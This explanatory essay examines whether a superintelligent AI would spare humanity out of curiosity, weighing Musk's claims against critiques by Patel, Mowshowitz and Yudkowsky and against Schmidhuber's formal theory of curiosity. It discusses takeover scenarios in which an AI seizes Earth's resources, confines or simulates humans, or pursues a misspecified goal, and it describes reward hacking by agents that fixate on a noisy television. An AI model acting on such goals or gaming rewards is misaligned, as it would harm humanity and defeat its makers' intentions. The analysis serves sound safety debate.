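# Would advanced AI keep humans for their variety and unpredictability?

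## The argument and what it has to show

The interest argument is one answer to the fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would wipe out humanity. Its proponents hold that a superintelligence would keep humans because they are novel, varied, unpredictable or entertaining, and the world would be duller without them. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, brought the argument to its widest audience by claiming that a curious AI would spare humanity.

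*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, explains that an AI's indifference could be enough to endanger people. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains.) Extra resources help with almost any goal, so a powerful system that cared nothing for human survival could take the land, energy and matter that people live on without any hostility toward them. An interest in humans looks like the right sort of remedy because it would give the AI some reason to keep them, and an AI might have that interest without being kind. It remains open whether an interested AI would keep humans at all and, if so, how many, under what conditions and for how long.

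### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Sotala and Yampolskiy, defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. An AI of roughly human ability might find people as puzzling as they find each other, but the interest argument is about a superintelligent AI, which may understand them far more easily.

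Something has terminal value for an agent that wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value for an agent that wants it only as a means to another aim. Most people value money instrumentally and friendship terminally. Sotala and Yampolskiy, following Bostrom, list humour, love, games, art and sport among the things humans value for their own sake, and trace these tastes to dispositions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A civilisation of artificial minds, with a different history, might share few or none of these tastes.

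The interest argument has two forms. An AI might enjoy watching people, much as people enjoy the theatre. Or it might get no enjoyment from this but study people because the results help with something else, such as forecasting how another evolved species would behave. In the second case, the AI would have no reason to keep studying people once it had learned what it needed.

A substitute is anything else that would give the AI the same novelty or entertainment, such as a simulation or a newly designed mind. Unpredictability is how far a thing's behaviour departs from a particular observer's forecasts. An encrypted message looks like noise to an eavesdropper, but anyone with the key can read it. So the fact that people surprise one another is weak evidence about how much they would surprise a superintelligence. Unpredictable things also aren't necessarily interesting. Nobody can predict exactly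 when a Geiger counter will next click, but most people would soon get bored of listening to one.

### Five steps

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI values novelty or entertainment, for its own sake or for some further use.
2. Humans supply it.
3. Nothing cheaper or better supplies it.
4. Supplying it takes living, free people; records or captives would not do.
5. The AI goes on wanting it.

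People reason this way about ordinary matters too. A hotel changes hands, and its pianist tells his family that his job is safe because guests and owners like live music. The new owner may not like music, or she may love music but not what he plays. She may enjoy his playing but get as much pleasure from a younger pianist at half the fee. She may want only him but be content with the recordings he made last summer, or keep him on under a contract that dictates every tune. Or she may let him play as he likes, then let him go in the autumn because she has heard everything he plays. In any of these cases, he loses the job he had in mind.

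The easiest of the five to grant is probably that humans supply some novelty. It is much less clear whether a superintelligence would value novelty. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, as Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise it, is that an artificial intelligence can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, so a powerful mind would not automatically value new things. They also repeat an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which an AI has most human values and lacks only the value of novelty. Such an AI might fill a solar system with minds that relive one highly satisfying experience again and again.

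Critics object most strongly to the claim about substitutes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss it in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even if a diversity of perspectives always helped superintelligences, an AI could get more diversity by designing a range of artificial minds, which could differ from each other far more than humans do and would use less energy. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that people arrive at such arguments by starting from a pleasant outcome, a world with humans in it, and then looking for a reason an AI might want it. They would rather start from what the AI wants and look for the most efficient way to get it. This is a fair test of the interest argument, but it counts against the argument only if there is a more efficient way than keeping humans.

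Freedom also needs a separate defence, as a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel shows. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how he looked for a principle to build into an AGI. He began with "maximise happiness", found it inadequate, and added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. An AI with that aim would have some regard for variety, but Goertzel still added choice, so that sentient beings could decide their own destiny. Growth alone does not specify who or what makes the patterns, or whether those makers have any say in it.

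The argument fails if any of its five steps fails, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones hold. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, for illustration, the whole argument would have about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 95 per cent each, it would have a 77 per cent chance. These figures represent the chance that an AI's interest in humans would be enough by itself to make it keep them. They are not estimates of human survival, because an AI might spare people for other reasons, such as caring about them.

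### What "keep" can mean

Someone who says that an AI would keep humans may have any of four quite different outcomes in mind.

Most people picture an AI that leaves humanity free. In this picture, billions of people go on choosing their own aims and acting on them, and the AI gives up whatever else it could have done with the planet. How much it would lose by doing so is disputed.

An AI could instead hold a small population in confinement. A critic of *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter to a future AI, argued that conserving three-toed sloths would take only a few thousand of them, not a billion. The critic granted that an AI might keep a small but genetically viable group of humans in case it later found a use for them. A group of eight thousand would be about one in a million of the people now alive.

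Simulated humans are programs that reproduce human minds closely enough to behave as people do. An AI could run any number of them, restart them and vary their circumstances. If they are conscious, their welfare would matter. But an AI could start the simulations even after every biological human had died.

The outcome that requires the fewest resources is an archive of brain scans, genomes, books and film. It would preserve the information without keeping anyone alive, so an AI that wanted only the information would lose nothing.

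Which of these outcomes follows depends on what the AI finds interesting about humans. If it wants to know what humans were like, records may be enough. If it wants to see what they would do next, it has a use for simulations or captives. It has a reason to leave people free only if their freedom gives it something that simulations and captives can't. Even a strong case that humans are worth studying is compatible with all four outcomes.

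### Trade and labour

People often confuse the interest argument with two economic ones. The first is that an AI would rather trade with humans than destroy them. It rests on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's result that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 circuits or inspect 50 sites, and a person can design one circuit or inspect two sites. In the time each takes to inspect one site, the AI could design two circuits and the person could design half of one. If the AI gives the person one circuit in exchange for one inspection, both gain.

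The gain from trade can be real even if people don't earn enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, but the market price of labour need not give people the resources they want. In the example, the AI would never pay more than two circuits for an inspection, so the person earns at most four circuits an hour. If food, water and shelter cost ten circuits an hour, the person starves even though the market is working as it should.

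Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* adds a condition that also applies to the interest argument. He imagines trying to get $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Even if you have a cookie, and Arnault wants it and would get more than $77 of value from it, the sale fails if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Sotala and Yampolskiy go further and argue that the trade argument assumes AGIs would lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans, replace them with a better trading partner and trade with that instead.

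Trade still differs from interest, because a trader has to offer something and receive something in return. In the interest argument, the AI gets what it wants by watching humans, so they do not need to offer anything. They also have nothing to withhold, so the AI would not have to pay them.

The other economic argument is that AI would need human labour. It does at present, and the dispute is about how long that will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, debate the arrival of "self-sufficient AI". This means AI systems joined to mines, factories, chip plants and robots that could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, with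 a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He points to the dexterity of the human hand, the cost of repairing robots, and tacit knowledge. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

Cotra raises the possibility that, before that point, an AI could get by with a thousand unskilled workers who wear cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI directs them. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because somebody has to be at each mine and each telephone pole. Even if Lee is right, the AI would not need most of humanity, and the people it did need would spend their days following instructions. The need for labour is a reason to keep some people for a while, possibly a long while, but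 it doesn't support the idea that an AI would value people for doing as they please.

### A search for such arguments in 2012

In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who was working on the survey, asked readers of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, to help him find sources for a category he called "They Will Need Us". This is the claim that AI is no great risk because it will always need something humans have and will therefore preserve them. Sotala was certain he had heard this often, but he had only two sources. One was the novelist Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. The other, judging by the replies, was the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no machine could equal the human mind. Sotala already had enough citations for the trade argument, so he set it aside and looked for people who had argued that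 destroying humans would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable, which is close to the interest argument's central claim.

The readers supplied more ideas than references. One pointed out that Lucas's argument, even if it were correct, would hardly give an AI a reason to keep people around. Another had interviewed the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who said an AI might keep humans because its dependence on them would be hard to remove completely, and because they would serve as a kind of backup, able to build machines again if the machines disappeared. Another reader recalled hearing that an AI would respect its creators, but had no source.

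The nearest thing to an interest argument came from a reader who proposed that many superintelligences would study their own origins in order to predict the aliens they might one day meet. Humans would survive as objects of study, even under an AI that wanted nothing except to make gold atoms. The objections arrived quickly:

- The motive would not protect anyone's lifespan or quality of life, and it could be satisfied by simulations or brains in vats.
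- A single generation would yield more than enough data. (The proposer thought the interest could last for billions of years.)
- Even an inexhaustible subject is worth keeping only if no other use of the same resources is better, and an AI could study other AIs or make new life forms to order.

During this exchange, one of the survey's authors asked for a separate write-up that the survey could cite, but there was none. The forum's readers had a special interest in the subject, yet they could name very few references. One thread is a small sample, though, and the lack of references does not prove that nobody had published the claim.

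Later that year, Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser said in a draft of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* that they had met nobody familiar with all the proposals they had gathered, and that they had not known them all themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy then issued the work as a technical report (2013). Sotala announced it as the first comprehensive survey of the field, covering at least every major kind of proposal.

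The 2015 journal version of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey has no heading called "They Will Need Us". Under "Do nothing", they list three positions: that AGI is distant, that it poses little risk, and that it would not matter if the machines killed us. They discuss the trade argument elsewhere and reply to it. They also discuss a proposal for "wise robots" that would recognise how far their own well-being depended on cooperation with humans. They reply that an AGI much more powerful than most humans might no longer gain from treating them well. They also mention Butler as an early advocate of war "to the death" against the machines.

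## Elon Musk's claim that a curious AI would spare humanity

Musk made the claim in April 2023, before he announced xAI. He told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would start "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the nature of the universe. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he thought such an AI was unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe".

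Musk launched xAI on 12 July 2023 with the mission to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Two days later, in a live audio talk on Twitter, he explained why he thought this mission was safe. He said the safest AI to build is a "maximally curious" and truth-seeking one, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity. Few people would dispute that, but an AI that removed humanity could replace it with something other than bare rock.

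In July 2025 Musk said that AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it turned out badly (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). His curiosity about the outcome therefore doesn't depend on the outcome being good. A curious AI might likewise be interested in what happens to people even if it is bad for them.

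### Who is supposed to understand the universe?

Musk argues that xAI's mission would keep humanity safe, so the mission's wording matters. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and xAI became SpaceXAI. In October 2026 Musk renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's "super intelligence" demand* links this to President Trump's order that federal agencies stop saying "artificial intelligence".

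The old mission of understanding the universe remains in places. Fortune (2026) found it in SpaceX's share-offering filing, between making life multiplanetary and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". In July 2026 the AI company's careers page, SpaceXAI's *Build AI that advances humanity*, still described the staff as "on a mission to understand the universe". But by September the emphasis on the company's site had changed. Under the heading *Understand the Universe*, SpaceXAI gave its mission as building AI tools that assist researchers, and said it built AI to advance "human comprehension and capabilities". A job advertisement under the newest name, SpaceXSI's *Exceptional Software Engineer*, describes the company as building super intelligence "to help humanity understand the universe".

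Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, distinguishes these two aims in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. If the goal is for humans to understand the universe, it requires humans, but if any mind will do, an AI could achieve it alone. An AI that faithfully pursued the company's recent wording would have to keep some people to explain things to, whether or not it found them interesting, though a small number might be enough. Musk's argument that an AI would find humans interesting concerns an AI that wants to understand the universe for itself.

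This wording doesn't show what goals the company's AI systems have. A company can publish any mission, but it still has to train an AI to pursue it.

Musk's recent remarks place less importance on humans than the company's adverts do. In October 2026, Cybernews' *"Super intelligence" fan Elon Musk promises to rename SpaceXAI* quoted him as saying that spreading super intelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then hands over to it, so humanity could succeed by that standard and still die out afterwards.

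### The exchange with Patel

Musk gave the fullest version of his argument in a 5 February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, who released it on his show, Cheeky Pint.

Musk first discussed whether humans could control AI. He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that if the trend continued, the human share of all intelligence would fall below 1 per cent. He didn't think humans could be in charge of something so much more intelligent, and said it would be foolish to assume that anyone could keep control if there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological. He thought people could still try to give the AI good values.

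Musk proposed that AI should value understanding the universe. He reasoned that a mind has to exist and be curious to understand anything, so an AI with this aim would want intelligence to last, grow and come in more types. It would also wonder where humanity was going. He concluded that it would care about "propagating humanity into the future".

Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans seemed like three separate aims. Musk answered that understanding requires intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness. That may connect the first two aims, but it doesn't connect either of them to spreading humans, because Musk expects almost all future intelligence to be AI. Patel noted that humans try to understand the universe without expanding chimpanzees' territory, and Musk replied that humans have at least made protected zones for them.

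Musk then said that he would tell Grok, his company's AI model, to expand human consciousness. This might be a sensible precaution, but it adds a second value to curiosity. If Grok spared humanity because its makers had told it to, that would not be evidence that curiosity was enough.

Patel also doubted that being good at finding the truth leads to good values. He said Soviet and Nazi scientists discovered real physics, but nobody would want them to become more and more powerful because of it. Musk replied that people stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it, citing the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said was nearly executed for wanting to go to the moon rather than make weapons. Patel pointed out that von Braun helped the Nazis anyway. Neither von Braun's rigour as an engineer nor his private beliefs stopped him from building rockets that were used against people.

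Patel asked why Grok would care about human consciousness. Musk replied that an AI trying to understand the universe would find humanity interesting and want to see how it develops. He said that he loves Mars, but that it is kind of boring compared to Earth because it's a bunch of rocks.

Patel asked whether humans, even if they are more interesting than rocks, are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. He suggested that they are less interesting than "the thing it could turn us into". Musk agreed that most of what colonises the galaxy will be robots, but said that an AI needs scope as well as scale, meaning different types of thing as well as more of the same. He argued that by eliminating humanity, the AI would gain only a very small number of extra robots or solar cells, but would lose the information associated with humanity and never see how humanity might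 have evolved.

Patel then supposed that the AI could make a million varieties of robot. In his scenario, humans stay on Earth, the robots get their own star systems, and the AI "just keeps us around because we're interesting". Musk said he was just trying to be realistic. He repeated that the aim should cover types of consciousness as well as the amount of it, but he did not explain what humans would add if the AI already had a million varieties of robot.

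### When is one more robot worth less than humanity?

Musk's reply about robots relies on diminishing returns. The more copies of something an AI has, the less it gains from another. Some made-up numbers can illustrate how much this argument proves.

Suppose an AI gives points to the societies it watches for how interesting they are, and has several equal plots, each with room for one society, robot or human. The first society of a given robot design adds 100 points, the second of that design adds 50, the third adds 33, and the nth adds 100/n. A human society adds 40. These numbers favour Patel, since they make the first society of a new robot design two and a half times as interesting as a human one.

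If the AI has only one robot design and two plots, it fills both with robots. If it has a third plot, it keeps the humans, because a first human society adds 40 points and a third robot society adds 33. If it filled a thousand plots with robots, the last society would add only a tenth of a point. Musk's reply works here even though the AI finds robots more interesting than people.

If the AI can instead build a million different designs, it can fill the next plot with a new design for 100 points, which scores more than keeping humans there. Humans become worth a plot again only after the AI has filled two million plots with two societies of each design, when its best alternative is a third copy for 33 points.

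Musk said in the interview that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. If so, an AI that captured all the Sun's output would have enough energy for two billion plots the size of Earth. It could build each of its million designs about 2,000 times, and yet another copy would add only 0.05 points, far less than the 40 points for keeping humans. But if the AI had a billion designs, it could fill all two billion plots with first and second copies, each worth more than humanity.

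| Robot designs | Plots | Best alternative use of the humans' plot | Result for humans (40 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 points | replaced |
| 1 | 3 | 33 points | kept |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 100 points | replaced |
| 1 million | 2 billion | 0.05 points | kept |
| 1 billion | 2 billion | 50 points | replaced |

So a million varieties of robot would not necessarily push humans out of a solar system with room for two billion societies. That depends on whether the AI runs out of room before it runs out of good new designs. It might run out of designs first, because the billionth could differ very little from those it had already built. But humans could lose their novelty in the same way. They are worth 40 points only if nothing else in the collection resembles them, and an AI that had already built thousands of roughly humanlike minds might gain only a point or two from keeping humans.

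Timing is also a problem, because the AI would not begin with two billion plots. Early on, Earth might be most of what it had, and the first row of the table shows what happens then, even with a single design. A patient AI might wait, since it could build more robots at any time but could not bring back humanity. It would have less reason to wait if its records were good enough to recreate people later.

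The number of survivors depends on the same kind of comparison. Suppose a reserve of 8,000 people would supply 39 of the 40 points. Everyone else would then add one point in total, and the AI would leave them their land only if every other use of it would add less than a point. If the AI has a single robot design, that happens once it has a hundred robot societies. With plenty of new designs, it would keep at most the reserve.

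Musk's argument about information has a similar weakness. The AI could find much of what he says it would lose in records, and it might learn the rest from a good enough simulation.

### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz disputes the assumption that the robots would be identical. He asks why an AI that cares about variety wouldn't make its robots different from each other. He likens Musk's position to saying that the AI has run out of ideas without trying any. Musk didn't explain in the interview why a vastly superhuman engineer would keep making the same robot. Still, an AI with many kinds of robot might also keep humans if doing so took few enough resources.

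Mowshowitz also complains that Musk compares humanity only with trivial alternatives, such as rocks. An AI that maximises something looks for the best option it has, so humans would have to beat everything else the AI could do with the same energy, including expanding further into space. And if the AI did choose humans, it might redesign them to be as interesting as possible, which Mowshowitz doubts they would enjoy.

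His other main objection is that Musk switches aims, starting with an AI that wants to understand the universe and ending with one that wants to watch interesting things. An AI could have the first aim without the second. Researchers who study a disease want to understand it, but most would be delighted to see it wiped out, with perhaps a few samples left in a freezer, whereas someone who enjoys watching a football league wants another season.

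Mowshowitz argues that, for an AI that only wants to understand, the question "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". More generally, an AI could make the universe easier to understand by making it simpler. Musk could reply that this is cheating, and that a truly curious mind would want to know what humanity would have done if left alone. Some curious people are like that, but the reply adds a requirement to the mission of understanding, because an AI could give a perfectly accurate account of a universe without humans.

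The difference also matters for the robots. Musk treats them as exhibits, which become dull when there are a million identical ones. An AI that wanted to understand the universe might instead use them as telescopes, laboratories and computers, and another identical telescope would still collect light. If every plot of equipment added 50 points' worth of understanding, the AI would replace humans worth 40 points, however many plots it already had. Returns to equipment probably diminish too, but not necessarily as fast as the pleasure of looking at the same thing again. Mowshowitz asks Musk to explain how his plan gets around instrumental convergence, the point that extra resources help with almost any goal. Musk didn't address it in the interview.

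### What survives

Musk does have a good answer to one of Patel's questions, which was why an AI would decide that humans are the most interesting thing that could colonise the galaxy. The AI could keep humans without deciding that. A collector who loves paintings may still keep one old clock, because it adds something that another painting wouldn't and takes up little wall space. An AI that valued variety could likewise have a reason to keep humans as one more kind of thing, even if it liked most of its robots better, as long as humans were distinctive and took few resources to keep.

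This reason is weaker than it sounds in the interview. It holds only if the AI values variety and doesn't find a better use for the resources humans take up. It also doesn't settle how the AI would treat the humans it kept. Shin was reminded of Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer destroys humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

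Musk presented his claim as uncertain. When Patel pressed him on why Grok would care about human consciousness, he said "These things are only probabilities", and that trying was better than not trying. He also called the idea his theory and the best goal he could think of. But his caution was mostly about whether an AI would stick to its mission. He was much more confident that an AI that did so would want to see humanity develop, which is the claim Patel and Mowshowitz disputed.

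Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that people don't yet have to depend on an AI finding them worth keeping, because they can still call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. He concedes that a ban isn't the default outcome, but he thinks ordinary political pressure could make one more likely.

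## Jürgen Schmidhuber's curious machines

Whether a curious AI would keep humans depends on what its curiosity consists of. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber defines curiosity precisely enough to program, and has been building small curious machines since 1990. He is better known for long short-term memory, a type of neural network that phones have used for speech recognition and translation. Teslarati quotes him as saying that he talked to Musk "for hours" and tried to allay his fears about the dangers of AI.

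Schmidhuber gives a better reason than Musk did for expecting a powerful AI to be curious. But his theory also implies that the AI will lose its curiosity about any subject that doesn't change, and he expects this to happen with humans.

### A reward for learning

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, begins with babies. Even when a baby is warm and full, it moves its eyes, fingers and tongue to find out what happens. It soon gets bored with things it already understands and with things it can't make sense of at all, so it keeps looking for something it doesn't understand yet but can easily learn. Schmidhuber argues that a simple mechanism produces this behaviour and also drives physicists, artists and comedians.

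A machine with this mechanism has two main parts. A predictor learns from everything the machine has done and sensed so far, and forecasts what will come next. A controller chooses the machine's actions. Each time the predictor learns something, the machine tests the old and new versions of it on the same data and rewards the controller for the difference:

reward at step t = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

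Schmidhuber calls this improvement "learning progress". The controller learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward, so it steers the machine towards experiences that improve the predictor. The machine's makers can also give it outside goals, for example by adding a penalty for bumping into things.

Schmidhuber often speaks of compression rather than prediction, but the two are closely related, because a machine doesn't need to store what it can predict. In a 2018 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he gave the example of the astronomer Kepler, who noticed that the planets' recorded positions lay more or less on ellipses. A short rule could then replace a long table of observations. His paper *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) defines the machine's reward as the number of bits it saves when it finds a shorter way to encode its history.

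Schmidhuber said in the interview that a general problem-solving machine would discover for itself that it is good to be curious. He would still build curiosity in from the start, because learning this from scratch wastes computing time. This supports the first step of the interest argument, that the AI values novelty, but mostly as a means to other ends. An AI that explored only for the value of information (how much a fact would help with its other aims) would have no use for facts about people that didn't help. Schmidhuber also said that evolution weeded out people who were too curious.

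### A constant, a coin and a pattern

Suppose a machine watches three sources that each print a stream of ones and zeros, and its predictor forecasts each new symbol. We can measure the predictor's error in bits per symbol, the average number of bits needed to record each new symbol given the forecasts. A symbol needs no bits if the predictor forecasts it correctly and with certainty, and one bit if the predictor can do no better than a fifty-fifty guess.

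The constant source prints only zeros, which the machine already predicts, so its error is always zero. The coin source prints the results of fair coin tosses, so the error stays at one bit no matter how long the machine trains on it. The pattern source repeats a long sequence, with a random misprint in about one symbol in eighty. At first the pattern looks just like the coin tosses, but the error falls as the machine learns the sequence.

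| Source | Error at each check (bits per symbol) | Rewards | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Learnable pattern | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9 |

The machine is rewarded only for learning the pattern. Its total reward is the starting error minus the latest error, because the intermediate errors cancel out. The misprints are random, so learning can't remove the last 0.1 bits of error, and the machine can never get more than 0.9 from this source. A machine that learned a thousand times faster would get the same 0.9 in a thousandth of the time, after which this source would give it no more reward.

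Schmidhuber's own measure counts the bits saved over the machine's whole history, so a discovery brings a larger reward if it applies to a longer record. Even so, the reward stops when there is nothing left to learn. *Driven by Compression Progress* makes the same point with music. A listener choosing the next song won't want the one he has just heard ten times in a row, or one whose rhythm is completely unfamiliar. He will do best with a song that is new to him but close enough to what he knows that he can pick up its pattern quickly.

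### What this means for humans

On Schmidhuber's theory, an AI is rewarded for learning to remove some of its errors in predicting people. It gets no reward for the errors that remain, which are no more interesting to it than coin tosses. People who make the interest argument often emphasise that humans are unpredictable, but that would not be enough to keep humans interesting, even if no machine could ever predict them completely.

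In the earlier illustration of Musk's robot example, a human society was permanently worth 40 points to the AI. If the points came from learning progress, they would fall as the AI came to understand the society. The robot societies would lose points in the same way, but the AI could redesign those.

The theory also bears on how many people an AI would want. *Driven by Compression Progress* describes how a machine that has seen many faces can store a typical face and record each new one as a small set of differences from it. If people's characters and habits can be compressed in the same way, an AI might learn most of what it could about human beings from the first few thousand people and very little from each one after that.

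A curious AI might not even need living people. Schmidhuber calls the data "holy" and recommends storing all of it, and his machine earns reward for finding new patterns in old observations. An AI with detailed records of human life could keep earning reward from them after everyone had died. It would need living people only for information missing from the records, and only if they were still a good use of its time. According to *Driven by Compression Progress*, the machine also gets bored with a subject if something else would be easier to learn about.

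On the other hand, the theory avoids Mowshowitz's objection that an AI could make the universe easier to understand by making it simpler. A machine rewarded for learning progress would gain nothing by doing this, because it compares its old and new predictors on the same data and so can't improve its score by switching to easier data. An empty universe would be like a dark room, which is Schmidhuber's example of something boring. Such a machine would have a reason to leave complicated things alone, at least until it had learned what it could from them.

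### Fascination, then neglect

Schmidhuber applies the theory to humans himself. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that AIs would be "super interested in us and their origins" as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation, but that in the long run they would be much more interested in other AIs. He made the same point on the Lex Fridman Podcast a year later, saying, "Once they understand it, they lose interest."

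His early experiments suggest why AIs might hold each other's attention for longer. Between 1997 and 2002 he built systems in which two learners, called the left brain and the right brain, earned reward by surprising or out-predicting each other. Each learner improved as the other did, so neither was a fixed source of surprises. Schmidhuber expects a future with trillions of different types of competing AI, and each could keep changing as the others learn to predict it.

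Schmidhuber (2024) predicted in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* that AI scientists would remain curious about how they emerged from human civilisation. But he guessed that only specialists, the "AI historians", would care about details such as who published what and when. These historians would need archives more than living people.

Schmidhuber doesn't find any of this alarming. He told the podcast that humans would have "some sort of protection through lack of interest", which reverses the interest argument. He reasons that almost all the matter and energy an AI could use is beyond Earth. By his figures, the rest of the solar system receives two billion times more solar energy than Earth, so AIs would move into space and have little to do with humans. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he pointed out that people don't kill all the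 ants just because they are smarter than ants, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its humans.

In *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, a summary of another interview, Scarfe (2025) credits Schmidhuber with the stronger claim that fascination with their origins would motivate AIs to protect life. It might do so while they were still studying life, but the theory gives them no reason to keep protecting it once they had finished.

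Some of his other statements are less comforting. In the interview with The Hindu, he admitted that humans have accidentally exterminated many species without knowing they existed. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he quoted one of his own papers, where he wrote that all attempts to ensure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He expected many users to give their AIs goals that partly conflict with those of humans. In the July 2026 interview transcribed in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), he said his view had not changed. He said people could merge with machines and become something very different, or stay human "for nostalgic reasons". Those who stayed human would play no part in shaping the world, and the expanded minds would ignore them.

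Schmidhuber may well be right that no AI would set out to exterminate people, but his forecast ends in the indifference that worried Sotala and Yampolskiy. Ants survive human indifference because there are so many of them in so many places, whereas humans all live on one planet. Even if most AIs left for richer places, a single one that stayed and sought Earth's materials would be enough to cause a catastrophe. With trillions of competing AIs, as Schmidhuber predicts, it is harder to be confident that none would.

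### Machines that watch noise

Rewarding a machine for its prediction errors is easier than rewarding it for its progress in reducing them. Schmidhuber rewarded errors in 1990, then switched to rewarding improvement in 1991. He illustrates the advantage of rewarding improvement with a room full of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains random noise. A machine rewarded for improvement soon learns to open the next red box. But one rewarded for its errors can keep earning reward from a blue box, because the noise keeps producing errors.

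A machine rewarded for the error itself would choose to watch the coin over the pattern. The coin yields a reward of 1 at every check, which comes to 100 after a hundred checks. The pattern yields 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, then 0.1 for each of the remaining 97 checks, which comes to 11.6.

Burda and colleagues (2018) tested the problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agents earned reward for errors in predicting the results of their own actions, and this was often enough for them to progress through video games without seeing the score. The team then put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agents an action that changed it to a random picture. Each new picture produced another error and therefore another reward. The agents took far longer to learn to reach the maze's goal with the television there, although some succeeded after enough training.

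Researchers have since used curiosity rewards to train language models. Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, gave two kinds of bonus to models learning to solve mathematics problems. One was based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model's own predictions. The other was based on how much several estimates of the model's future reward differed. The bonuses raised scores on a mathematics competition benchmark by about three points, but neither measures learning progress. This is only one paper, and its bonuses have nothing to do with an interest in people, but it is an example of developers rewarding something easier to measure than what Schmidhuber means by curiosity.

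### Stand-ins for curiosity

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a related objection to Musk's plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Developers can't type a goal into a modern AI. They reward some behaviour and punish other behaviour, and many different goals could lead to the behaviour they reward. Alexander imagines an AI that uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It passes every test of curiosity its makers can think of, but it may have learned to want a stand-in for curiosity.

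A curious AI might, for example, want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, its most reliable way to do this would be to destroy the solar system, because then there would be no atoms left to locate. Or it might value complexity as information theory measures it. By that measure, humans are more complex than moon rocks, but random noise is more complex still, so the AI might eventually replace people with noise. Alexander calls this an exaggerated scenario, but he suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would score something humans find very boring above anything they find interesting.

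The television in the maze is a small working example of this. Schmidhuber's definition would rule out both of Alexander's scenarios, since neither noise nor emptiness produces learning progress. But that helps only if the developers can get his definition into the AI. Training an AI to act curious may give it some other definition that leads to the same behaviour in every test.

A machine rewarded for learning progress could also get more reward from an endless supply of puzzles than from people, if each puzzle were just hard enough to teach it something quickly. Schmidhuber has already described a program along these lines, called PowerPlay, which doesn't need people to supply its problems. It searches for the easiest problem it can't yet solve, learns to solve it without forgetting its earlier solutions, and then searches for another.

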